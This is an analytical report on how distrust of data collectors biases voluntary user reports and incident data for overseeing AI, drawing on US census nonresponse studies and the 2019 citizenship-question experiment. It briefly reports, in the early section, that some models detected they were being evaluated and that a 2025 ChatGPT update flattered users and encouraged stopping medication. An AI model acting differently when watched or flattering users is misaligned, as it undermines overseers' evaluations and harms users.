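# Public trust and participation as a constraint on collecting data for AI oversight

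## How loss of trust distorts voluntary data

Much of the evidence about how artificial intelligence behaves after its release comes from people who are free to withhold it. They choose whether to report a harm, answer a survey or let their conversations be analyzed. Regulators, government testing institutes, outside auditors and the AI companies themselves all depend on these choices, and therefore on whether the public trusts whoever is asking. Statistical offices, hospitals, tax authorities and police forces have faced the same problem for much longer, and researchers have measured it far better in those settings.

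Tests before release cannot replace voluntary reports from users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that developers run such tests mostly in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. After release, a company has its own logs, but these don't show what users did after the conversation ended. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore lists users, along with auditors, researchers and incident-tracking bodies, as outside sources that effective monitoring needs. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained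 online that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not foreseen the problem and withdrew the update about a week later, after enough people had posted about it.

Such facts reach overseers by three routes. User reports are accounts of an AI system's behaviour from people who used it or were affected by it. Incident data record events in which an AI system contributed to harm or, under broader definitions, to a near miss. Population-level feedback is information about a whole user population, which researchers draw from surveys or aggregated conversation data.

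*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that pooling reports from developers and users narrows the gap between what industry knows and what government knows, and lets both act on a hazard sooner. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that companies inconsistently collect data on how people use AI applications, including user feedback, and that this collection raises unresolved privacy concerns.

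### Privacy, confidentiality and trust in the collector

Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, distinguishes between privacy and confidentiality, two terms that people often use as synonyms. The paper adopts the 1971 definitions of a US presidential commission on federal statistics. Privacy is control over whether anyone collects information about oneself at all. The commission described it as a right to decide whether, and how far, to disclose one's thoughts, feelings and personal circumstances to the government. Confidentiality means that information, once collected, is not passed on in a form that identifies the person. The commission required confidential data to be safe from any disclosure that could publicly identify or harm the respondent, and immune from legal process, so that no court or police force could demand them. A chatbot company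 that must hand over conversations under a court order does not meet this standard, even if its encryption is good.

Change of use means using data for a purpose other than the one people supplied it for, and it can happen without a leak. If a company trains its next model on users' complaints, it has done something those users did not agree to, even if no outsider ever sees a complaint.

Trust in the collector is the belief that whoever gathers the data will keep its promises about use and confidentiality. Mayer explains that people lose control of their information once they hand it over and can then rely only on the collector's promise. If they doubt that promise, their only protection is to hand over less. Some don't return the form at all, while others skip questions or leave a member of the household off the form. In the focus groups Mayer reviewed, recurring worries included that agencies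 would share the data with one another and that someone would use the answers against the people who gave them.

A collector can lose respondents without breaking any promise, because people act on whether they believe their answers are protected, even if that belief is wrong. Federal law protected the answers Mayer was writing about, but many people did not believe it did. Mayer also thinks distrust probably spreads, so that a company that sells its customers' details makes people warier of every organisation that asks for information. This is a plausible conjecture, and if it holds for AI, a regulator could lose reports because of something a chatbot company did.

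Trust in the company that collects the data is different from trust in the AI system. Several students in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) were suspicious of the companies that own chatbots. One did not know where the information went, or how open OpenAI was about it. Another reasoned that a firm giving its chatbot away must make money some other way, perhaps by selling data. People can feel more trusting toward the chatbot itself. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed empathic, and some confided details of grief and trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy. Both findings come from interviews, so they show that the two attitudes can differ, but not how often they do.

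People who distrust the AI have a reason to look for faults and complain about them, while those who distrust the collector have a reason to keep quiet, so the two kinds of distrust can push reporting in opposite directions.

The best evidence for the first effect comes from vaccines. *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States* (Asch, Luo and Chen, 2024) analysed 620,456 reports of ill effects after vaccination in the United States. A 10% increase in a state's Republican vote was associated with 5% higher odds that a vaccine recipient or clinician would report an ill effect, and 25% higher odds that they would report a severe one. How a state votes is only a rough stand-in for suspicion of the vaccine. But side effects themselves probably don't vary with the vote, so the likelier explanation is that people in more Republican states were readier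 to notice ill effects, blame the vaccine and report them.

With AI, the two attitudes are harder to separate because the collector is often the company that made the product. Dai and colleagues distinguish collection by that company, by an organisation that uses the product (such as a hospital gathering its clinicians' reports on an AI note-taker) and by an outsider such as a government or a charity. The company knows most about the system and can repair it, but users who distrust the company must complain to it directly, and a bad experience may discourage them from trying again. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) describes a few users of AI companions who had tried to report harm to the platforms and met deflection, blame or silence. An outsider avoids this problem but knows little about the system beyond what the reports contain. A scandal about a chatbot could easily increase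 complaints to a regulator while reducing complaints to the chatbot's maker.

### When missing people bias an average

Nonresponse always makes a survey less precise. It also makes the answer wrong when the people who supply data differ from those who don't in what the survey measures, an error called selection bias.

Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, sets out the standard formula. Suppose that each person in a population has some chance *p* of taking part, and some value *y* of the quantity of interest. For a harm, let *y* be 1 for people who suffered it and 0 for everyone else, so that the average of *y* is the harm rate. People with a high *p* turn up among the respondents more often than people with a low one. The respondents' average is therefore, roughly, an average over the whole population in which each person counts in proportion to *p*. Subtract the true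 average and what remains is

bias ≈ Cov(*p*, *y*) / *P*

where *P* is the mean chance of taking part. In words, the bias of a respondents' average is roughly the covariance between the chance of taking part and the quantity measured, divided by the mean chance of taking part. The covariance is the degree to which the two move together across people. Bethlehem writes it as a product of three terms, *R* × *S*p × *S*y: the correlation between *p* and *y*, and the standard deviation (the spread) of each.

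The bias is zero if everyone is equally likely to take part, even if that chance is one in a hundred, because *p* then has no spread. It is also zero if people differ in their readiness to take part but the differences are unrelated to the harm, because the correlation is then zero. A low participation rate (the share of the people asked, or eligible, who supply data) therefore does not by itself imply bias, but it magnifies any covariance between *p* and the harm, because the covariance is divided by *P*.

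When loss of trust lowers the response rate, it also raises the maximum possible bias. If *p* is each person's probability of responding and *P* is its average, the standard deviation of *p* cannot exceed √(*P*(1 − *P*)). The bias therefore cannot exceed *S*y × √(1/*P* − 1), where *S*y is the standard deviation of the quantity measured. At the 60% response that Statistics Netherlands used to get, the limit is about 0.8 standard deviations. Bethlehem compares this with a 2006 Dutch web survey that anyone could fill in. About 170,000 of 12.8 million adults responded, so *P* was about 1.3% and the limit was about 8.6 standard deviations, roughly ten times as high. A feedback form inside a chatbot is much more like the web survey than the official one.

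The practical lesson Bethlehem draws at one point, that low response rates will lead to large biases, holds only if the covariance stays constant as the rate falls, and the record suggests that it often does not. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) concludes that falling response rates have increased the potential for bias but not necessarily the bias itself. It cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between response rates and bias. The Pew Research Center ran the same questions twice, once with its usual 25% response rate and once with a longer effort that reached 50%, and 77 of the 84 results were statistically indistinguishable.

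Nonresponse biased other surveys in the same volume. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of a census that almost everyone had answered. American surveys overstate volunteering because people who volunteer for charities also tend to volunteer for surveys. That error persists within each demographic group, so weighting (counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population totals) does not remove it. Nonresponse causes bias when people's reasons for not responding are related to the subject of the survey. People who are too busy to answer a pollster may hold much the same opinions as everyone else, but those who stay silent for fear of exposure are quite likely to have something to hide.

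### An example with a million chatbot users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, and 100,000 of them are wary of whoever collects data about it. The wary users suffer some harm at a rate of 5%, perhaps because they bring the chatbot more sensitive problems, while the rest suffer it at a rate of 1%. That makes 5,000 wary users and 9,000 others who are harmed, or 14,000 in all, for a true overall rate of 1.4%. An overseer asks every user whether they have suffered the harm. Within each group, harmed and unharmed users are equally likely to answer, and everyone who answers tells the truth.

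| Wary users taking part | Other users taking part | Overall participation | Reports of harm | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 8,400 | 1.40% |
| 20% | 60% | 56% | 6,400 | 1.14% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 2,800 | 1.40% |

With 60% of both groups taking part, the overseer hears from 600,000 people, 8,400 of whom report the harm, and the estimate of 1.4% is exactly right. If the wary users then lose trust and only 20% of them answer, overall participation falls from 60% to 56%, a change that would worry few survey managers. But the number of reports falls by 2,000 and the estimate drops to 1.14%, almost a fifth too low, even though nothing about the chatbot has changed. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is −0.00144, which divided by 0.56 is −0.0026, and 1.4% minus 0.26 percentage points is 1.14%.

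In the last row, participation falls to 20% in both groups. The overseer loses two thirds of the reports, but the estimated rate is still correct. Anyone who judged the three surveys by their participation rates would mistakenly trust the second far more than the third.

Voluntary feedback can also overstate harm. A participant in one of the workshops behind the NIST report warned that users tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or that only unhappy users respond. If 40% of the harmed users in the same million responded but only 20% of the unharmed did, the estimated rate of harm would be about 2.8%, twice the true rate. Real feedback probably contains both errors, with wary people missing and angry people over-represented, and it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which error is larger.

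### What a count of reports measures

The overseer in the example also received answers from people who had suffered no harm, which most reporting schemes do not. A complaints form or an incident database collects only reports of harm, a limitation Dai and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal. Such a scheme can produce a total but not an average across respondents. Flores Cervantes (2016), in *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments*, shows that an uncorrected total is biased even in cases where the average is not. In the first row of the table, the estimated rate is exactly right, but the count of 8,400 still misses 40% of the people harmed.

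Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify three things that a raw count of incidents mixes together. Written as a product, they are

number of reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

Exposure is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. Harm per exposure is how often it did occur, which is usually what an overseer wants to know. The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that someone reports. In the example, the count begins as 1,000,000 × 1.4% × 60%, or 8,400. After the loss of trust, it is 1,000,000 × 1.4% × 45.7%, or 6,400. The reporting rate fell much further than overall participation because the people who stopped reporting had suffered more than their share of the harm. An overseer who still assumed a 60% reporting rate would calculate a harm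 rate of 1.07% and wrongly conclude that it had fallen by almost a quarter.

A fall in the number of voluntary reports may mean that systems have become safer or that a smaller share of the people harmed are reporting the harm, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. A steady count can also hide growing harm. If use of a system doubles and the number of people harmed doubles with it, but the share of them who report halves, the number of reports stays the same.

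The reporting rate depends on several steps. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a case enters a public incident database only if someone detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, and keeps a record that reaches a person willing to report it; the database must then pick up the report and count it as within its scope. Trust in the collector mainly affects willingness to report, while distrust of the AI has an earlier effect, on whether people blame the system at all.

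Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The total number of these conversations (the exposure) tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the number with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per exposure therefore fell by almost half. Over the same two years, matching entries in one public incident database rose from two to twelve, so someone who read only the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures about its own users to every other company's chatbots. The researchers calculated a probability of only 59% that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell.

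Analysts can partly work around underreporting by tracking the trend in a count rather than its level. A database that always catches one case in fifty gives a total that is far too small, but its trend is still sound. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel between periods. A loss of trust, however, changes the reporting rate between the periods being compared, so it appears in the trend as a change in harm.

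## Privacy worries and returns in the US census, 1990 to 2026

If Mayer is right that people who doubt a promise of confidentiality protect themselves by giving less information, households that distrust the US Census Bureau should be less likely to return their census forms. The census is one of the few places where researchers can check this. Every ten years the bureau sends a form to almost every household and records which forms come back, so it can compare what people tell an interviewer about privacy with whether they returned the form.

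The same law requires people to answer the census and the bureau to keep their answers confidential. If a household does not mail back its form, the bureau sends an enumerator, a temporary worker who records the answers in person. It sent out nearly half a million enumerators in 2000 (Martin, 2007, *Changes in Public Opinion During the Census*). Each unreturned form therefore costs the bureau money, but only some of the households that do not return one go uncounted.

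### Matching worries to returned forms

Singer, Mathiowetz and Couper (1993), in *The Impact of Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns on Survey Participation*, linked face-to-face interviews from the summer of 1990 to that year's census records. Almost 90% of the people approached took part, and 97.6% of the addresses matched. People who worried about privacy or confidentiality were less likely to have mailed back their census form, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. The effect was not very large. It also differed between black and white respondents, so an average for the whole country may describe neither group well.

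Singer, Van Hoewyk and colleagues repeated the exercise for the 2000 census in *Final Report on the 1999-2000 Surveys of Privacy Attitudes* (2001). The polling company Gallup telephoned one sample of adults between July and October 1999 and another between April and July 2000. It asked them about the census and privacy, and then for their address. The Census Bureau matched 2,182 of the 3,655 respondents to its files. About 86% of those matched had returned their census form.

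In the 2000 sample, people who thought law enforcement agencies might misuse census data were less likely to have returned their census form. Each additional point on the scale measuring this belief lowered the odds of a return by about 20%, which would reduce a household's chance of returning its form from 86% to about 83%. Receiving the long form, a version with many extra questions that the bureau sent to a minority of addresses, nearly halved the odds.

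Singer and colleagues also found that demographic characteristics and the type of form explained 6.6% of the variation in returns. Adding people's attitudes, including views on privacy, data sharing and the importance of the census, raised the figure by 2.5 percentage points, to 9.1%. The calculation left out trust in the bureau's promise of confidentiality, because Gallup had asked only some of the respondents about it, so distrust of the bureau may matter somewhat more than the 2.5 points suggest. Even a small effect can be expensive. With about 120 million households to count, a three-point fall in the return rate would mean enumerators had to visit more than three million extra households.

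Gallup's 1999 interviews, held five to eight months before the forms went out, complicate this result. The attitudes people reported then did not significantly improve predictions of who would return the form, and those who expected misuse were, if anything, slightly more likely to return it. Perhaps worries change quickly and only recent ones affect behaviour. Another explanation, which would weaken the result, is that the 2000 interviews took place after the forms had arrived, when people who had thrown theirs away had a reason to complain about privacy.

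*Privacy Concerns and the Census Long Form* (Martin, 2006) offers some evidence against the second explanation. Martin, a Census Bureau researcher, analysed five online surveys from March and April 2000 and a follow-up that asked people what they had done with their forms. Some respondents stated their worries before the forms went out and others afterwards, and worry predicted worse cooperation in both groups. The table compares people who gave a worried answer to at least one of three questions about the census with people who gave none.

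| Form received | Privacy worry | Answered every relevant question | Left blank questions they did not want to answer | Did not return the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | 98% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Short | Some | 89% | 8% | 2% |
| Long | None | 82% | 10% | 2% |
| Long | Some | 59% | 26% | 14% |

The last row covers only 25 people, and all of these figures are self-reported. Still, worried people mainly left questions blank and less often failed to return the form, so a collector who counted only returned forms would miss most of the reaction.

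Martin's 2007 paper cites an earlier Census Bureau study that found no clear trend in concern about privacy and confidentiality between 1980 and 1990. Yet such concern predicted lower mail response in 1990 but not in 1980. Smith's *Trends in Non-Response Rates* reports that the initial mail return rate fell from 75% to between 63% and 65% over the same decade. The effects in the matched studies look too small to account for most of that fall. Opinion polls are an uncertain guide for any data collector, because the same amount of public worry can go with quite different behaviour ten years later.

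The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Evaluation* found no strong link between privacy worries and how people chose to respond. It also did not find that such worries stopped people from answering online, which was a new option for most of the country. However, people whom an enumerator counted held different views about the census, and different beliefs about the harm that answering could do, from people who responded on their own. This difference is consistent with the earlier matched studies, even though the first two findings seem to contradict them. It is also closer to what those studies measured, because in 1990 or 2000 the people whom an enumerator counted would have appeared in the data as households that had not mailed back a form.

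One result from 2020 is harder to reconcile with the others, because people who worried less about the bureau's use of records from other agencies were more likely to leave a question blank on a paper form. Perhaps they assumed that the government already had the answer.

### Why surveys about distrust miss the most distrustful

People wary enough to throw away a census form are also likely to refuse a telephone survey about it. The 2000 study lost such people at several stages. Almost 40% of the people Gallup tried to interview did not take part. Of those who did, about one in six gave no address, and the bureau could not match some of the addresses it received. The final analysis covered just over a third of the original sample.

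Singer and colleagues compared the respondents they had matched with those they had not. The odds of a match were lower for people who considered the census an invasion of privacy, by about 45% in the 1999 sample and about 20% in the 2000 sample. People who would not state their income were also harder to match. Losing these people makes privacy worries look rarer than they are. It also weakens the measured link between worry and returns, because it leaves the mildly worried to be compared with the unworried. Singer and colleagues concluded that their results probably understate the effect of privacy concerns. The 86% return rate among matched respondents supports this conclusion, since it was ten percentage points higher than in the 1990 study, which had matched nearly everyone.

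Puerto Rico shows how survey answers can mislead when many people don't respond. The bureau commissioned a separate telephone survey there in 2000 because so few residents were returning their census forms. Respondents were far more likely than people in the rest of the United States to believe that the bureau protected their data, and they felt a stronger duty to cooperate. These answers suggest that distrust did not explain the low return rate, but about a third of the population had no telephone, and 42% of the people sampled did not answer. The researchers acknowledged that the people they missed might have thought quite differently, or that respondents might not have said what they really believed.

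Answers about trust also depend on who asks. Around the time of the 1990 census, two organisations asked people whether they trusted the bureau's promise of confidentiality. Martin reports that the answers were 13 percentage points more favourable when the bureau's own interviewers asked. An AI company that surveys its users about whether they trust it with their conversations should expect the results to overstate trust in the same way, and should also expect the users who trust it least to be the least likely to respond.

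For the 2020 census, the bureau's researchers held interviews and focus groups with people who were unlikely to answer either the census or a survey about it, and observed community events. Such work can uncover worries that a questionnaire misses, but it cannot show how common they are.

### Experiments with confidentiality statements

Experiments offer little evidence that a collector can recover any returns lost to distrust by explaining its safeguards better. In *Effects of Benefits Appeals, Mandatory Appeals, and Variations in Statements of Confidentiality*, Dillman, Singer and colleagues (1996) tested a version of the census form on 30,000 households, with one of two confidentiality assurances displayed prominently. Completion rates did not differ significantly between the two assurances. A statement that the law required a response did raise completion, even when it appeared only on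 the envelope, but collectors of voluntary reports about AI can't use that message.

A more detailed legal notice may put off the people with most at stake. In *The Fine Print*, Buskirk, Kirchner and colleagues (2018) varied the legal notice in a US government survey about debt collection. The longer version named more of the bodies that might receive the data, including the Department of Justice. The response rate was 18.9% with the longer notice and 19.8% with the shorter one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But among people more likely to have had a debt in collection, the longer notice lowered the response rate from 15.1% to 12.9%, which was statistically significant. These were the people the survey most needed to hear from. Buskirk and colleagues treat this result as an exception to a general finding of no effect. They made several comparisons, so it could have come out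 significant by chance.

Van der Haer and Meidert (2014), in *Undisclosed privacy. The effect of privacy rights design on response rates*, expected prominent privacy assurances to backfire by suggesting that sensitive questions were coming. They invited 2,623 first-year students at a German university to an online survey and varied the emphasis on privacy. In their main analysis, a longer assurance in the invitation, bold type and a consent checkbox each had no significant effect. In a further check, the long invitation and the checkbox together made students more likely to abandon the survey. Van der Haer and Meidert also write that most early census studies found that assurances reduced willingness to take part. This overstates the evidence, because at least one study they cite, Singer and colleagues (1990), measured people's worries and did not test assurances.

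There is better evidence that telling people honestly how their data will be used can lower response. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Results From the Social Security Number, Privacy Attitudes, and Notification Experiment* (2004) describes a randomised experiment the bureau ran during the 2000 census. Households whose cover letter told them about the use of records from other federal agencies mailed back fewer forms than households that received no such notice. A detailed notice lowered returns no more than a general one. The notices were accurate, and they concerned data sharing, which was the subject of many of the worries in Mayer's focus groups.

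Assurances of confidentiality also seem to do little to increase trust. The 1990 and 2000 census mailings both explained the legal protections, but Martin found that trust in the bureau's promise did not rise after either mailing and fell slightly after the second. Martin suggests that sceptics either did not read the assurances or did not believe them. The bureau's publicity campaign in 2000 probably taught more people that the law requires confidentiality. But among those who knew the law, Singer and colleagues found no increase in the share who trusted the bureau to obey it.

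### Changes to census confidentiality and counting rules in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration changed one of the protections behind the bureau's promise. For the 2020 census, the bureau had added small random errors (noise) to its published figures to prevent anyone from using them to identify individuals. boyd (2026), in *Today's Census News is a Big Deal*, reports that the White House ordered the bureau to stop using such techniques, effective immediately, and return to older ones, which withhold or round figures. The *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026), from the Census Project, a coalition that lobbies for the census, relays a critical statement predicting less privacy, less usable data or both.

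In August, a dispute followed over a bureau report on voting by noncitizens. According to boyd, who has written a book about the census and strongly opposes these changes, political operatives produced the report inside the bureau and published it without naming its authors or explaining its methods. boyd adds that the report's own figures showed no effect on the election. boyd does not allege that anyone passed identifiable census answers to another agency, but a politically charged report about immigrants from the agency that counts them could easily make people doubt that their answers are safe.

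Then on September 9 the bureau proposed new rules for the 2030 census. According to the Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026), the proposal would leave noncitizens without a green card (permanent residence) out of the population count that determines how many seats each state gets in Congress. It would also remove the questions on race and ethnicity. The public had until October 13 to comment.

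To leave some noncitizens out, the bureau would have to learn people's immigration status, either by asking them or by checking other agencies' records. The experiment in 2000 suggests that somewhat fewer people would return their forms if told about the use of other agencies' records, and a citizenship question has its own drawbacks. Removing the race question would also make any damage harder to detect. Nonwhite respondents were less likely to return their forms in 2000, and without data on race, the census alone couldn't show whether that gap had widened.

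Bad publicity alone may reduce census returns less than the bureau's defenders fear. A controversy over the long form broke out in the first week after forms arrived in 2000. Yet 89.9% of people who recalled only negative publicity returned their forms, compared with 80.9% of those who recalled none. Singer and colleagues suspected that people who follow the news are more likely both to hear criticism and to return forms. It would also be hard to blame a low return rate in 2030 on the events of 2026 alone, because response to the American Community Survey, the bureau's large continuing household survey, was already declining (Census Project, *August 2026 Census Project Update*, 2026).

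### What Californians said they would do

The next census is more than three years away, so the only evidence about participation is what people say they intend to do. The Institute of Governmental Studies (IGS) at the University of California, Berkeley, polled 2,787 registered voters in California between October 19 and 25, 2026. In *2030 Census*, Kim (2026) reports that 72% said they would definitely take part in 2030, including 91% of those confident that the Census Bureau would keep their information confidential and 61% of those who were not. Only 46% of voters under 30 said they would definitely take part, and they were also much less confident of confidentiality than voters over 65. In *Una cuarta parte de California duda en responder al censo de 2030*, Velázquez (2026) attributes reluctance among Latinos and immigrants to fear that their data will reach the federal government.

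A 30-point gap is far larger than any in the matched studies. If the confident and unconfident groups were the same size, it would account for about 12% of the variation in people's answers, roughly five times what attitudes added in the 2000 study. This may be partly because the poll asked about trust in confidentiality, which the 2000 calculation left out. Distrust may also have a stronger effect now than it did in 2000. But the poll measured what people say they will do, and there are good reasons to expect a smaller gap in actual returns.

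The poll counted everyone who answered anything less than "definitely" as hesitant, and many of them will probably fill in the form. By then they will have seen advertising, reminders and a notice that the law requires an answer. The attitudes that Gallup recorded in 1999 failed to predict returns less than a year later, and the Berkeley poll was taken years before the census it asked about, which leaves more time for opinions to change. It is also easy to express distrust to a pollster, because refusing a hypothetical request has no consequences.

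In the 2000 experiment, asking for Social Security numbers, which Americans use for tax and benefits, reduced census returns far less than people's survey answers suggested. Only 55% of people told Gallup that they would give the census their number. When the bureau asked some households for the numbers of everyone living there, mail response fell by just 2.1% in areas that the census usually covers well and 2.7% in areas that it covers badly. The comparison is imperfect because the request was voluntary, so a reluctant household could return the form with that line blank.

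The poll could also err in the other direction, because it covered only registered voters, who are citizens. It left out the immigrants whom the September proposal would exclude, who have the most reason to fear how the government might use their answers.

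## A randomised test of the citizenship question

In the summer of 2019 the Census Bureau ran a very large randomised experiment to test whether households would be less likely to return a census form that asked if each person was a US citizen. Unlike opinion polls, it measured what people did rather than what they intended to do. Random assignment also avoided a weakness of the matched studies of 1990 and 2000, which compared people who may have differed in many ways besides their worries.

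The first Trump administration had announced in March 2018 that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. Critics warned that the question would lower response and make the count more expensive and less accurate, and opponents sued. The Supreme Court ruled against the government on June 27, 2019, two weeks after the first test mailings went out, and the administration dropped the question on July 2. The Census Bureau continued the test, as it had said in its replies to public comments that it would, whatever the Court decided.

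### The official result

The bureau chose 480,000 addresses across the country, with extra addresses in areas where many noncitizens lived, and randomly assigned half to receive a form with the citizenship question and half to receive the same form without it. Households could answer online, by mail or by telephone until August 15. The bureau sent no enumerators to households that did not answer, so the test measured only self-response, meaning answers given without a visit.

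According to the Census Bureau's *2019 Census Test Report*, the self-response rate was 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bureau concentrated on this total because it needed to know how many enumerators to hire for 2020. It concluded that the question would not have changed its staffing plans, which is reasonable given a half-point difference.

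The Census Bureau's *2019 Census Test Preliminary Results* (2019) went further and reported "no difference" in response. A footnote defines this as no statistically significant difference, but an imprecise test can miss a real effect. *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response* (Brown and Heggeness, 2024) reanalysed the test and put the standard error of the difference at about a third of a percentage point, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.2.

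Earlier studies had predicted a much larger effect. Bureau researchers estimated that the question would deter at least 9 million people from responding on their own, according to WCBE, a public radio station. Brown and Heggeness, who had both worked on the bureau's predictions, review several others. In a 2018 survey by Barreto, 14.1% of Latinos who were willing to answer the census said they would not do so if it asked about citizenship, as did 5.5% of white respondents. Kissam and colleagues found in 2019 that undocumented immigrants would be 55 percentage points less likely to take part.

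Those surveys, like the Berkeley poll, asked about intentions. The bureau's researchers had instead compared response to the 2010 census with response to the American Community Survey, which asks about citizenship but is also far longer, so its length could have put people off. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, concluded that the randomised test's findings were quite different from those on which the court case had relied.

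The official report did find lower response to the citizenship form in some places, including neighbourhoods where more than 4.9% of residents were noncitizens. MPR News' *Census Bureau finds Latinos, Asians sensitive to now-blocked citizenship question* (2019) gives a difference of 1.1 points in majority-Latino areas and as high as 2.4 points in western areas where at least a fifth of homes had a Spanish-speaking adult with limited English.

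### Linking the addresses to government records

The bureau had to compare neighbourhoods because it couldn't tell who lived in households that didn't respond. Brown and Heggeness instead matched the test addresses to administrative records, the data government collects when it runs tax, benefit and health programmes. For about 80% of the addresses, the records showed who probably lived there, whether or not anyone had answered. Social Security files gave people's citizenship and country of birth. Tax files identified holders of an ITIN, a tax number for people who cannot get a Social Security number, many of whom have no legal status. When the bureau told households about this kind of record sharing in 2000, fewer returned their forms.

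The table shows how some types of household responded to each form. A household can belong to more than one type.

| People in the household | Response without the question | Response with the question | Online forms abandoned without the question | Online forms abandoned with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 52.0% | 51.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Only US-born white people | 70.4% | 69.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
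| A US-born Black person | 35.5% | 35.3% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| A US-born Hispanic person | 40.8% | 39.4% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| A noncitizen from Latin America with a Social Security number | 34.7% | 32.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| An ITIN holder | 27.5% | 24.4% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

The citizenship question reduced response most in households with an ITIN holder. Their response rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, so the question deterred about 11% of those who would otherwise have answered. It had hardly any effect on households with a US-born Black member, although barely a third of them returned the form, with or without the question. A group can have a low response rate for reasons unrelated to the question being tested.

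The ITIN result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though comparing this many groups will probably produce a chance difference or two. If the question had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about twice in 10,000 tests. When Brown and Heggeness analysed all the groups together, ITIN households were the only ones whose response fell significantly more than that of households containing only US-born white people. The extra fall was 2.8 points, or 2.4 after they adjusted for income, housing, household size and similar factors. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025. KUNR's *A new study quantifies how a citizenship question would likely hurt census* reports that this version also found that the gap between the two kinds of household widened by more than two points.

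Most of that gap exists even without a citizenship question. ITIN households were 43 percentage points less likely than US-born white households to return the ordinary form. They made up 2.4% of the addresses in the test, but only about 1.3% of responses to the ordinary form and 1.1% of responses to the form with the question. Dropping the question would therefore recover only a small part of the responses the census loses from these households.

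### Why the averages barely moved

Because ITIN households were a small share of the sample, the 3.1-point fall among them lowered the national response rate by only 0.07 points, too little for even a test of 480,000 addresses to detect. If every ITIN household willing to return the ordinary form had thrown away the one with the citizenship question, and everyone else had responded the same way to both, the national rate would have fallen by about 0.66 points, which is barely statistically significant at the 95% level. An analyst with only the national rates could therefore hardly have told whether the question had no effect or had stopped all ITIN households, the people with the most to fear, from responding.

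Neighbourhood averages dilute the effect in the same way. The bureau's highest noncitizen category included every neighbourhood where noncitizens made up more than 11.1% of residents, so many of these neighbourhoods had mostly citizen residents. If one household in ten includes an ITIN holder, a three-point fall in those households' response rate lowers the neighbourhood's rate by only 0.3 points.

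Brown and Heggeness found no significant evidence that the question reduced response more in neighbourhoods with more noncitizens, immigrants or Hispanic people. The official report had found lower response in some of these areas, but it tested only whether response fell there, not whether it fell more than elsewhere. Brown and Heggeness infer that having a vulnerable person in the household matters much more than having vulnerable neighbours.

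The average effect can therefore be near zero even when the effect is large in the group that a data collector most needs to hear from. An AI company could easily overlook such an effect. If it showed half its users a notice saying that a regulator may read their complaints, the number of complaints might barely change even if the few users who had confided something illegal or shameful stopped complaining. To find out, the company would have to identify those users from something other than their complaints and include enough of them in the test. But searching private conversations for the most vulnerable users could itself destroy their trust.

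### Abandoned forms and missing people

As in Martin's surveys from 2000, some people responded but held back information. The response rate misses much of this behaviour, because the bureau counted a partly completed form as a response if it contained enough information.

People who opened a paper form could see the citizenship question at once, while online respondents reached it only after answering several questions about the first person in the household. This may be why the question slightly lowered returns by mail, from 16.0% to 15.7%, but had no detectable effect on returns online.

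However, the citizenship question raised the share of online forms that people abandoned partway through from 1.08% to 1.66%, an increase of 53.6%. The share roughly doubled in ITIN households. It also rose among US-born white households, who had no immigration status to protect, so some people may have objected to the question itself. But people in ITIN households abandoned 1.6% of online forms at the citizenship question, compared with 0.14% in US-born white households.

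Other respondents left household members out. The online form began by asking how many people lived in the household and then asked about each of them. For households of two or more, Brown and Heggeness compared the number stated with the number the respondent then described. About 3.3 people were missing per 100 households without the citizenship question and about 4.6 with it, an increase of 36.3%. In ITIN households, the figure rose from 12 to 24. This measure probably overlaps with the count of abandoned forms, since someone who stops at the first person's citizenship leaves everyone else undescribed.

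Brown and Heggeness also compared the number of people described on each form with the number whom government records placed at the address. Records can be out of date, but errors should be about equally common in both halves of the test. Across all households, the question made no significant difference. In ITIN households, it raised the average number of missing people from 1.66 to 1.85, but this result was weaker after the adjustment for income, housing and other factors.

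Among households that mailed back the form with the citizenship question, about 16% of ITIN households left that question blank for at least one member, as did almost 18% of households with a noncitizen from Latin America who had a Social Security number. The figure for US-born white households was under 3%.

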